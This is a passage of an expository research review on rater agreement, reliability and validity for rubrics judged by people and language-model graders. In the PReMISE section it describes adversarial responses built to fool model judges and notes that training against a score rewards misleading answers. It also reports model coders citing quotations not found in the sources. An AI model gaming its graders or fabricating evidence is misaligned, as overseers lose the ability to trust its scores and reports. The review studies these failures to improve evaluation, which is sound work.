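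The type of text may affect agreement. The essays answer a small number of set prompts, so raters see many attempts at the same task, while web arguments cover more varied material. But a narrow type of text doesn't raise agreement on every criterion. The linguists' alpha for cogency was higher for restaurant reviews (0.41) than for debates, while their alpha for effectiveness was 0.19 for reviews and 0.33 for debates. The review pilot had only 50 texts, so these differences could easily be smaller or larger in a new sample.

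Subject matter can have a similar effect. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether answers to scientific questions stated particular claims. Their alpha was 0.75 for questions on sepsis but 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure comes from just 16 claims.

The most convincing explanation for the German results is that the criteria require less judgment from the rater. A teacher can judge whether an essay's content serves its goal without deciding whether its premises are true or its conclusion deserves belief. Criteria for relevance to a prompt, structure and style also concern the writing more than the reasoning. Li and Ng's persuasiveness trait is a partial exception, since it concerns the argument and still came close to the agreement threshold. But persuasiveness is still easier to judge than soundness, because a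 reader can find an essay convincing without checking its claims.

Readers also often agree more on overall scores than on narrower ones, because random errors partly cancel in a total. The Redpine Science experts had an alpha of 0.53 on whether an answer stated a given claim. When the researchers instead scored each whole answer by how many claims it covered, individual experts matched the consensus of the others with an intraclass correlation of 0.74. Comparing one expert with a consensus also raises the figure, but a rubric's total can still be more reliable than its criteria. This helps only developers who need just the total, since finding out which criterion an answer failed still depends on the individual judgments.

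### Arguments about research

Scientific arguments might seem easier to agree on, since reviewers share technical knowledge and can check many premises against the paper. For *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 graduate students in AI to judge criticisms and questions in reviews of 40 conference submissions. Five groups of three students each worked on papers close to their own research. They used a five-point scale to score whether each criticism was factually correct and whether the paper already answered each question.

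In preliminary discussions, Ryu and colleagues found that people disagreed when a criticism contained both true and false premises or relied on an unstated false one. Each person adjusted the score according to how much they thought the false premise mattered. Suppose a reviewer correctly says that a paper tests only two datasets, wrongly says that both are small, and concludes that the results may not generalize. One rater might forgive the mistake because the main point still stands, while another might mark the whole criticism as wrong.

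The researchers therefore had a language model write out each argument's stated and unstated premises, and used a logic program to check that the premises implied the conclusion. Human raters then scored the premises one by one, so they no longer had to judge validity. The five groups of raters still had a median alpha of only 0.489 across all the annotations, and the best group reached 0.663. These values were calculated after raters reviewed the items on which they differed by at least two points. They couldn't see each other's scores, but knowing which items were in dispute may have improved agreement. On the other hand, most scores were 4 or 5, which tends to lower alpha.

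In *PremiseCheck* (2026), two people agreed better on a narrower question. They read experts' explanations of why 178 review comments were wrong and decided whether each comment contained a factual error or an error of judgment. Their kappa was 0.70, which is the usual threshold. But classifying errors that an expert has already found and explained is much easier than judging the comments from scratch.

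Raters can also disagree because they trust different sources. For *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), two students labelled the effects of small edits to the context of emotional arguments. They agreed on 75% of the items, with a kappa of 0.57. In one disputed case, one annotator considered both Congress and the American Medical Association credible, while the other judged the two institutions differently, so they may have disagreed without either misreading the text.

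### What people label consistently

People agree most about what an argument contains. They usually agree on which side it takes, as Gretz and colleagues' crowd annotators did. In the German essays, annotators labelled passages as claims, premises or other components with an alpha of 0.81. Trained raters can also agree on how an author reasons. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), research assistants reached sufficient agreement on whether court decisions were formalistic, although that label describes the style of reasoning, not its quality.

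Agreement already begins to fall when raters have to judge how the parts of an argument relate. Raters of German essays reached an alpha of only 0.58 when deciding whether one component supported another, attacked it, or had no relation to it. Some of that disagreement carried over from earlier decisions about where the components began and ended.

Readers agree even less on the criteria for a sound or cogent argument. Among the three experts who rated debate posts, alpha was 0.41 for the relevance of the premises, 0.33 for their acceptability and 0.27 for whether they gave sufficient support. This order may not hold in another sample, because the pair of experts who agreed most did so about equally on all three. But all three criteria fall below a threshold of 0.7, as does cogency as a whole. Under that threshold, a rubric for everyday arguments could include a criterion such as "states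 which side it supports", but not "gives enough reason to accept the conclusion".

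## Do preference judgments do better on the same material?

Low agreement on criteria favours preference judgments only if annotators agree more often when they compare the same texts. The experts who disagreed about whether a debate post gave enough support for its conclusion might have disagreed just as often about which of two posts gave more support. Testing this requires both kinds of judgment on the same texts.

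One reason to expect preference judgments to do better dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing two objects than at judging one by itself. In an example from Mejía Ramos and colleagues, people are more consistent about which of two rooms is hotter than about how hot either one is. Education researchers have used this idea to build a marking method called comparative judgment. Judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into scores.

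### Legal work judged both ways

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to the same 30 legal tasks by both methods. The tasks came from a private collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company, and include redrafting an indemnification clause in the client's favour and preparing questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

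A fair comparison needs a standard of quality that comes from neither method. Yang and colleagues made one by having the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels. The prompts for a task were identical except for a quality profile, which specified "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, with the method alternating from task to task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

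| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order, after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments to calculate a rank correlation for each task, then averaged the correlations over the tasks. A correlation of 1 means the three levels were ranked in the intended order, and random orders average 0, so the pooled rubric scores did little better than chance.

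The gap is much smaller for individual judgments, at 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). Pooling magnified it, with an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in a task. If comparisons are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time when each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. These rough predictions are not far from the 91% and 57% in the table.

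When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. This is about what their accuracy predicts, since two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would match on 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of comparisons. Judges who disagree almost half the time can still recover the right order when their judgments are combined, as long as they tend to favour the right level in each pair. Applying an agreement threshold to single comparisons would have ruled out the method that recovered the order better.

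The rubrics did poorly partly because most criteria didn't separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent with intermediate answers on one criterion at a time, both received the same points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent answer received more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned the same six dimensions as the prompts, but they mainly covered completeness. A lawyer who noticed that one answer handled an ambiguity better may have had no criterion under which to record it.

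Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap, since the study tested only one for each task. The intended order is also uncertain, because it is based on what the prompt asked for. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and the language model GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. But the GPT-5.4 check used comparisons, so it may have favoured levels that comparisons can detect. The prompts also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas real work is often strong in one respect and weak in another.

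### How much of the advantage comes from length

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the better answer (the one from the higher level) was also the longer one. The lawyers matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly didn't choose by length alone, but length could still have influenced them.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers redo 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

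The researchers interpret this with a simple model. Let $L$ be the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$, then

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437.$$

This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With length balanced, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer about 57% of the time. The interval for $Q$ puts that figure between 50.7% and 63.2%, which includes the rubrics' 54.2%. Length may also have helped the rubric scores, but nobody measured by how much, so the study doesn't establish that comparisons would still do better if all the answers were equally long.

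Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions. Rewriting the weaker answers may also have improved their content, in which case the model overestimates the effect of length.

Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice matched the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or may have valued something that the prompts did not vary. Either would be another reason to be cautious about using the intended order as a measure of legal quality.

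### What pooling does to reliability

Majority votes are one form of pooling, and averaging scores is another. Suppose a share $r$ of the variance in one rater's scores comes from real differences between the items, and the rest comes from independent errors. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the real differences unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

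$$r_k=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It has the same form as the standardized Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of test items. If one rater has a reliability of 0.57, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.57/(1 + 2 × 0.57) = 0.80. Grades that individually miss a threshold of 0.7 would therefore meet it when averaged across three raters.

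The grades collected for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) show a similar effect. The 46 annotators judged how well documents met the need behind a search query, which is an easier question than whether an argument is sound. Two annotators came within one step of each other on a 0-to-4 scale in 77.8% of cases. The average grades of two independent panels had a rank correlation of 0.77. If each panel had three members, the formula gives a single annotator a reliability of about 0.53.

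Pooling raters makes rubric scores more reliable, as it does preferences. The three experts who rated debate posts had an alpha of 0.38 for cogency, and by the formula the average of four such experts would reach 0.71. A developer whose rubric fails the test could therefore add raters and keep the rubric. Comparing one rater's rubric score with the pooled choices of 17 lawyers would credit preferences with an improvement that comes from having more raters.

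However, the formula counts any tendency that raters share as a real difference between items. If every lawyer slightly prefers longer answers, pooling more lawyers' judgments won't correct this and will make the final order follow length more reliably.

Comparisons also lose their speed advantage when there are many answers to rank. Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about ten comparisons per item for reliable scores. For 100 legal answers, that means 1,000 comparisons, or about 32 hours at the lawyers' median speed. Scoring each answer once with the rubric would take about eight hours, so 32 hours is enough time to score each answer four times.

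### Agreement on research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, measured agreement on preferences directly, using comparisons they had collected to train a model that writes rubrics. For each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports by language models, three experts from a pool of 16 chose the report they preferred. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Agreement varied by topic:

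| Topic | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 |
| Daily life | 0.371 |
| Arts | 0.348 |

Lv and colleagues attribute the spread to how far claims in each field can be verified. That is plausible, but even law falls well short of 0.7. If a developer applied the usual threshold to preferences as well as criteria, both methods could fail and the test would support neither.

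The researchers deliberately made the pairs difficult by filtering out weak reports and keeping only the two best for each query, because their model would have learned little from easy choices. Experts would presumably have agreed more often on random pairs.

A kappa of 0.43 could arise in two very different ways. If every pair is equally clear and the experts make independent mistakes, each expert picks the better report about 83% of the time, and the majority of three is right about 92% of the time. At the other extreme, all the experts agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. More raters would help in the first case but not in the second, because neither report is better in the remaining pairs. The share of unanimous verdicts can't distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 57% in both, close to the observed 57.8%.

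Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on how accurately a model could predict these preferences. That is correct only if all the disagreements are on pairs that are toss-ups. If every pair is equally clear, a model could match the majority verdict about 92% of the time.

### Agreement among mathematicians

Mathematicians have produced much higher figures with comparative judgment. Mejía Ramos and colleagues used nine proofs that a certain cubic equation has no solutions other than 1 and 4. The proofs ranged from a single line of algebra to a picture and a computer calculation. Each of 38 mathematicians made 20 choices about which of two proofs better explained the result. When the researchers repeatedly split 16 of the mathematicians into two groups of eight and scored the proofs from each group's choices, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average.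 The same procedure with all 38 gave 0.95.

Both figures describe agreement between groups. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 0.88 for groups of eight corresponds to about 0.48 for one mathematician's 20 choices. From that value, the formula predicts 0.95 for groups of 19, which matches the second result. The mathematicians shared an idea of what makes a proof explanatory, but much of the high agreement comes from pooling their choices.

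Many of the pairs were also easy. The scores ranged from 1.52 to −2.70, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap that large means the top proof beats the bottom one about 99% of the time.

The mathematicians may not have judged exactly what the researchers asked them to. Two of the proofs used the same argument, but one wrote out more of the steps. The researchers had told the mathematicians to ignore how an audience might receive a proof, yet the shorter version scored 1.70 points higher, which corresponds to being preferred 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect the extra detail made the longer version harder to follow.

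They contrast their results with a 2016 study by Inglis and Aberdein, in which 112 mathematicians rated one proof on 20 adjectives and did not show a high level of agreement. The contrast is weak evidence that comparing works better than rating, because the 2016 study used a different proof and "explanatory" wasn't among its adjectives.

In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019) applied both comparisons and criteria to the same texts. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 mathematicians to explain in at most 40 words what mathematicians mean by proof. Another 29 mathematicians then judged the answers in 1,941 comparisons. Scores from two random halves of these judges correlated at 0.68. For ten judges who had not studied mathematics beyond the age of 16, the correlation was only 0.39, so the experts were probably responding to mathematical content and not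 just to good prose.

Two researchers also coded each answer for 15 features, such as whether it described a proof as an argument. Their pooled kappa was 0.79, although Davies and colleagues consider this an overestimate because the coders had discussed the codes at length. Agreement on the features passed the usual threshold, but the features explained only 38% of the variance in the comparison scores. Those scores had a reliability of 0.83, so the features explained less than half of even the reliable variance. Davies and colleagues designed the codes to describe the answers, not to grade them, so a rubric designed for grading might have done better.

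### Why a kappa on criteria and a kappa on pairs are not comparable

The kappa for a rubric and the kappa for preferences can differ even when the raters are equally consistent, so a developer who has both can't choose between the methods just by picking the higher value.

One reason is that the agreement expected by chance rises when most answers meet a criterion. When comparisons show the two answers in random order, the left and right positions each win about half the time, so chance agreement stays at about 50%.

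For comparisons, kappa even depends on how the researcher labels the choices. The lawyers' agreement was 55.3%. If the researcher calls the two levels A and B at random for each pair, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.11. If the labels are "higher level" and "lower level", the lawyers' shared tendency to choose the higher level raises chance agreement to 55.7%, and kappa for the same judgments falls to −0.01.

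The difficulty of the pairs matters even more. Suppose raters give each answer a score with reliability $r$ and always prefer the answer they scored higher. If true quality and errors follow normal distributions, the kappa for their choices on random pairs is

$$\kappa=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r.$$

A reliability of 0.57 on scores therefore becomes a kappa of 0.39 on choices, although the choices come from the very same scores. A choice records only which answer is ahead, so a small error can reverse it when two answers are close. Changing the pairs changes kappa again:

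| Pairs shown to the same raters | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap in quality half as large as for random pairs | 58% | 0.16 |
| Random pairs | 69% | 0.39 |
| Typical gap twice as large as for random pairs | 82% | 0.64 |

Lv and colleagues' selection of close pairs lowered kappa in this way, and Somani's hand-picked contrasts between proofs raised it. A kappa for preferences is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they chose the pairs.

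The two agreement figures can also come from different items. In the legal study, more than one lawyer scored the same answer on 206 occasions, and the reliability of those scores was 0.442. Only three comparisons were judged by more than one lawyer, so Yang and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.133 from how often each level won across different versions of the answers. They warn against comparing the two numbers. Doing so would favor the rubrics, even though the rubrics were worse at recovering the intended order.

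A fairer approach is to use both methods to choose the better answer from the same pairs. One group of raters scores each answer with the rubric, and the higher-scoring answer counts as the rater's choice. A similar group chooses directly, and the developer compares how often raters agree within each group. Schmidt and colleagues did only the first half of this. They used each annotator's grades to infer which of two lists of search results that annotator preferred, but never asked for a direct choice.

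## Does high agreement show that the rubric measures the right property?

Raters can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure, needs separate evidence.

Suppose two graders mark 100 proofs. Fifty are valid, 30 contain errors that both graders catch, and 20 contain a gap that both miss. Both graders accept the same 70 proofs and reject the same 30, so kappa is 1. But they wrongly accept 20 proofs, so their accuracy is 80%, and 29% of the proofs they accept are invalid. The earlier formula linking kappa to accuracy would give their accuracy as 100%, because it assumes that graders err independently.

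If a grader who catches every error, including the gap, joins the other two, the new grader agrees with each of them on only 80 proofs, and Fleiss' kappa for all three is 0.71. A developer who drops the new grader as an outlier raises kappa to 1 but lowers the graders' average accuracy from 87% to 80%. Several of the studies of essays and arguments took the same risk by choosing raters partly for how well they agreed.

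### How agreement can rise while the measurement gets worse

**Shared blind spots.** Let $e$ be each grader's error rate and $c$ the correlation between their errors. If errors are equally likely on valid and invalid proofs, exactly one grader is wrong with probability $2e(1-e)(1-c)$. On a balanced set, this gives

$$\kappa = 1-4e(1-e)(1-c).$$

The same kappa of 0.70 can then come from graders of very different quality:

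| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each grader at a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.21 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 50% |

In the last row, the graders' verdicts have nothing to do with validity. They agree only because they share the same irrelevant habits.

Measuring $c$ requires items whose true status is known, and ordinary agreement studies don't have them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. Together, they provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, even when the models came from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

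Other studies of model judges found similar overlap. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, individual judges matched human raters on whether answers were correct with a kappa of about 0.8, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores correlated at about 0.83 between model judges, 0.71 between people, and 0.65 between a model and a person. The models' closer agreement therefore partly reflects something they don't share with human raters.

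Human graders may share fewer errors than models trained on similar data, but they may share more if they took the same courses and calibrated their marks together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automatic judge made mistakes in the same places. One possible explanation it gives is that the original raters followed conventions missing from the rubric. The teaching assistants had a similar advantage over the grading system because they knew what their course allowed.

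High agreement can also depend on which two annotators are compared, so one pair's agreement doesn't show that annotators in general share a standard. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and a clinician agreed on 47 of 50 judgments, for a kappa of 0.88. Kappa between that clinician and a second one was only 0.47, though the author attributes part of the drop to skewed labels.

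Raters can agree because they all respond to the same surface cue, such as length. Suppose two graders accept every proof longer than a page and reject the rest. If 35 of the 50 valid proofs and 15 of the 50 invalid ones are that long, the graders agree perfectly (kappa is 1) but judge only 70% of the proofs correctly. The lawyers' apparent preference for longer answers could have raised their agreement in the same way.

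*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges agreed relatively well on explicit signals, such as whether a response refused a request involving violence, and particularly poorly on cultural sensitivity. The judges may have been right about refusals, which are easy to see. But a developer who keeps only the criteria with high agreement will tend to keep those that judges can assess from an obvious cue in the response.

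Raters may also agree without finding evidence in the text. When Caban checked the quotations that accompanied his model coders' labels, some did not seem to appear in the papers. He notes that a missing quotation doesn't make a label wrong, but it means some of the agreement had no demonstrable basis in what the coders read.

The last criterion for the polynomial problem asks for a proof that a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots. Graders may disagree about what counts as a proof. If the developer narrows the criterion to "gives a reason why such a polynomial has a nonreal root", graders will find it easier to agree, but the faulty answer will earn the points for its two examples, without a proof.

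Each round of revision in an agreement study encourages changes like this, because the developer sees kappa rise but not what the new wording leaves out. The only question on which Caban's coders agreed well was which coefficient a paper reports. If he had kept only that question, his study would have passed the agreement test but could no longer have measured misuse. Narrowing a criterion is harmless only when other criteria cover what the revision removed.

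### Consensus and fact among mathematicians

*Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) distinguishes whether a judgment reports a fact from whether mathematicians agree on it. Mathematicians could reach a spurious consensus by all making the same mistake, or they could disagree about something that has a right answer. A survey can therefore establish whether they agree, but not whether there is a fact for their judgment to match.

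Inglis and Aberdein add that the distinction matters less for some properties. They ask how a proof could be explanatory if no mathematician finds it so, or lack beauty if most mathematicians find it beautiful. They consider it enough to study whether mathematicians agree about such qualities.

Whether an argument persuades an audience depends on how that audience reacts, so agreement among its members is direct evidence of persuasiveness. Validity and the truth of the premises don't depend on the readers. For example, a proof with a gap is invalid even if every reader accepts it. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence for the properties that developers most want to check when they evaluate reasoning.

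In a 2016 study, Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate one proof on 20 adjectives. The short proof was of the Sylvester-Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. It came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of especially elegant proofs, which calls it "simply the best". Inglis and Aberdein combined 16 of the ratings into scores for aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

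On every dimension, some mathematicians gave the proof high scores and others gave it low ones. About 60% rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics and 32% above. One group of 51 found it beautiful, precise, useful and simple. A second group of 25 rated it high only for utility, and the remaining 36 rated it low on everything. Neither research area nor career stage significantly predicted the ratings.

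Cronbach's alpha was between 0.74 and 0.88 on all four dimensions, above the conventional threshold of 0.7 for internal consistency. The scales measured each mathematician's opinion consistently, but the mathematicians disagreed with each other. Those who called the proof "ingenious" also tended to call it "striking", while others rejected both adjectives.

The study used only one proof and did not assess whether the proof was valid. Later work suggests that mathematicians agree more about beauty than these ratings imply. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) used comparative judgment and found agreement within and across groups of British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. In a doctoral thesis, Sa concludes that mathematicians generally agree in their aesthetic judgments but seem to disagree about which criteria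 make something beautiful. If so, people can reach the same judgment for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't confirm any particular list of criteria.

### High agreement and easy exploitation

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested agreement and one aspect of validity on the same rubrics. They studied general rubrics that apply to many prompts, with language models as judges, and audited each rubric on four axes:

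- **Structural adequacy:** whether each criterion measures one thing, is consistent, has a clear scope, and allows a judge to apply it from the available record.
- **Reliability:** whether different judges reach the same results, and whether one judge's results survive repeated runs and rewordings of the rubric.
- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric captures the qualities behind recorded human preferences.
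- **Adversarial robustness:** how easily a response can earn a high score while violating the purpose of the criterion.

Roy and colleagues measured agreement by having three models score 500 pairs of responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion, then calculating Krippendorff's alpha. They measured exploitability by having an attacking model write 500 responses per criterion, each designed to score well while breaking the criterion's intent. A judge scored these responses, and a separate verifier model that couldn't see the scores decided which were real exploits. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of these responses that scored at least 7 and that the verifier confirmed as exploits.

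The table compares six methods of producing rubrics. The first two columns of values cover HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless chatbot responses, and the last two show averages across four datasets.

| Rubric source | Alpha, HH-RLHF | Fool rate, HH-RLHF | Alpha, average | Fool rate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.811 | 29.5% | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.805 | 68.7% | 0.558 | 51.7% |
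| AutoRule | 0.762 | 53.1% | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.752 | 54.0% | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.719 | 54.0% | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.614 | 31.6% | 0.319 | 29.7% |

On HH-RLHF, AgentEval and Inverse CAI have almost the same alpha, but attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded more than twice as often. Five of the six sources would pass a threshold of 0.7, but more than half the attacks succeeded on four of those five. In the averages, sources with higher agreement were if anything easier to exploit (correlation about 0.4), though six sources are too few to establish a trend.

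A low fool rate doesn't always mean that a rubric is good, either. Auto-Rubric has the lowest average, but on one dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, which left little to attack. Roy and colleagues argue that specific criteria give an attacker a clearer target. For example, if a criterion requires evidence-based claims, an attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary without real support.

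They also repaired their own rubrics by adding rules about what not to reward. One revision reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Another reduced the fool rate to 29.9%, with an alpha of 0.488. A developer who chose among the three versions by agreement alone would have kept the original, which was the most exploitable.

The verifier makes mistakes too. In a check of 42 high-scoring responses, it flagged 22 as exploits. A panel of three people confirmed 16 of these and found three more it had missed. If its errors are similar for every rubric, the true rates are about 14% lower than reported, but the gap between AgentEval and Inverse CAI remains. The verifier was also one of the three models used to measure agreement, so it may miss some of the same problems the judges miss.

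We can't assume these rates apply to human graders. A mathematician might see through an imposing but irrelevant citation that fools a model grader, and the attacks were designed to succeed, unlike the answers in a typical agreement study. But for human graders too, agreement on ordinary answers doesn't measure resistance to misleading ones. This matters most when a model is trained against the score, because training then rewards it for finding misleading answers.

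### Repeatable scores that fail validation

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared model scores with an outside measure. They used 348 responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation, from organizations and citizens who had submitted a text and completed a survey. A language model scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, on concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. The intraclass correlation between runs was at least 0.994 on every scale.

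The scores barely correlated with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answer on explainability (0.16) as with the one on rights, so it may have measured a general tendency to raise concerns.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think the two measures captured different things. The model judged whether the text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. They don't treat the survey as the truth, and a score for what organizations emphasize in public could still be useful. But using that score to measure how concerned organizations are would be a mistake, and agreement across five runs could not have revealed it.

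Five runs of one model are also more like one person reading a text five times than like five independent readers, so the near-perfect agreement is unsurprising. The runs are an extreme case of raters with the same training.

### Why agreement is still a useful screen

None of this makes agreement worthless, because low reliability limits how well a score can track any property. Write a rater's score as $X = S + E$, where $S$ is the part that raters share and $E$ is the rater's individual error. Reliability is $r = \mathrm{Var}(S)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Let $T$ be the true property, and assume that $E$ is uncorrelated with both $S$ and $T$. Then

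$$\mathrm{corr}(X,T)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_T}=\mathrm{corr}(S,T)\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_X}=\mathrm{corr}(S,T)\,\sqrt{r}\;\le\;\sqrt{r}.$$

A reliability of 0.70 limits the correlation between ratings and the true property to 0.84. One expert's cogency scores for debate posts, with an alpha of 0.38, can't correlate with true cogency at more than 0.62. The limit is 0.35 for one crowd worker's decisions about whether to recommend arguments for a speech, which have a kappa of 0.12. A developer can reject such single ratings without knowing the right answers.

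The factor $\mathrm{corr}(S,T)$ measures how well the raters' shared standard tracks the property, and agreement alone isn't enough to estimate it. In the opening example, reliability is 1 but the correlation between the graders' marks and true validity is 0.65. In the consultation study, the limit was above 0.99 but the correlation for safety was 0.03.

To estimate $r$ from agreement, a developer must also assume that the raters' individual errors are uncorrelated with each other. If raters make the same mistakes, those mistakes become part of $S$. Measured reliability then rises, so the limit is still correct but less informative.

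The limit can fail if the raters' errors tend to go in opposite directions. Suppose the quality of a proof is the sum of two unrelated parts, its calculations and its logic, which vary equally. One expert scores only the calculations and another only the logic. Their scores have a correlation of 0, so by the formula neither can correlate with overall quality. But each correlates with it at 0.71, and the sum of their scores measures it perfectly. Without the assumption, the limit for two equally good raters is $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, or 0.92 at a reliability of 0.70. Before discarding a criterion, a developer should check whether the raters were looking at different parts of the answer.

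Disagreement also helps locate difficult items. In *CulturalRiddles*, human raters disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers on which two model judges disagreed, and on about 3% of the others. Agreement is weaker evidence about an item's difficulty, because raters who miss the same problem can still agree.

High agreement can make a consistent bias more misleading. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often biased judges produce a statistically significant difference between systems that do not differ. For most agreement measures on rating scales, this risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The risk on rating scales probably peaks at high agreement because a small, consistent bias is more likely to produce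 a significant difference when there is little random error.

### Checks that use known answers

To test whether raters' shared standard is right, a developer needs items whose correct ratings are known independently of those raters. For example, the developer can take proofs that specialists have verified, change one step in some of them so that it no longer follows, and have graders apply the rubric to all the proofs without knowing which were changed.

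The results give the share of planted errors graders catch and the share of valid proofs they wrongly reject. In the opening example, the graders would catch none of 20 planted gaps of the kind they both overlook, despite a kappa of 1. Small samples are less conclusive when graders do well. If they catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit). If they catch all 60 in a larger sample, that limit falls to 5%.

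Planted errors cover only the faults that someone thought to plant. A developer should also include natural faults, such as a model using two examples to prove a general claim, or a gap that readers found in a proof after it was accepted. Proofs with a version verified in Lean can serve as known valid items, provided someone has checked that the prose and formal versions match.

Examples with known answers can also help a developer decide how to combine several raters' votes. Hossain and colleagues found that the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

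Everyday arguments often have no answer key for whether their premises give enough support. A developer can instead change one feature of an argument and predict how its score should change. Removing the only evidence for the conclusion should lower the sufficiency score, while correcting only the spelling should leave it the same. If the score changes with the spelling but not the evidence, it is measuring the wrong property, even if the raters agree closely.

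The developer can check whether a criterion has become too narrow by asking specialists to write a bad answer that meets it. This is a manual version of the attacks in *PReMISE*, and it can be done before anyone trains a model on the rubric. The proof by two examples is already such an answer for the weakened criterion in the polynomial problem.

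## Does agreement among people carry over to an automatic grader used in training?

Agreement studies measure how consistently people grade, but the grader in a training run is usually a language model, because training needs far more marks than people could give. Gunjal and colleagues built a medical set of about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each, and sampled 16 answers to a question at a time during training. Marking every criterion separately would take about 2.4 million marks for one pass through the set. Agreement between people therefore helps only if a model applies the criteria as they did and still does so after training has changed the answers.

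### Where people agree, models tend to agree with them

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, three people and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions. Krippendorff's alpha among the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, and only three of the 14 tasks reached 0.7.

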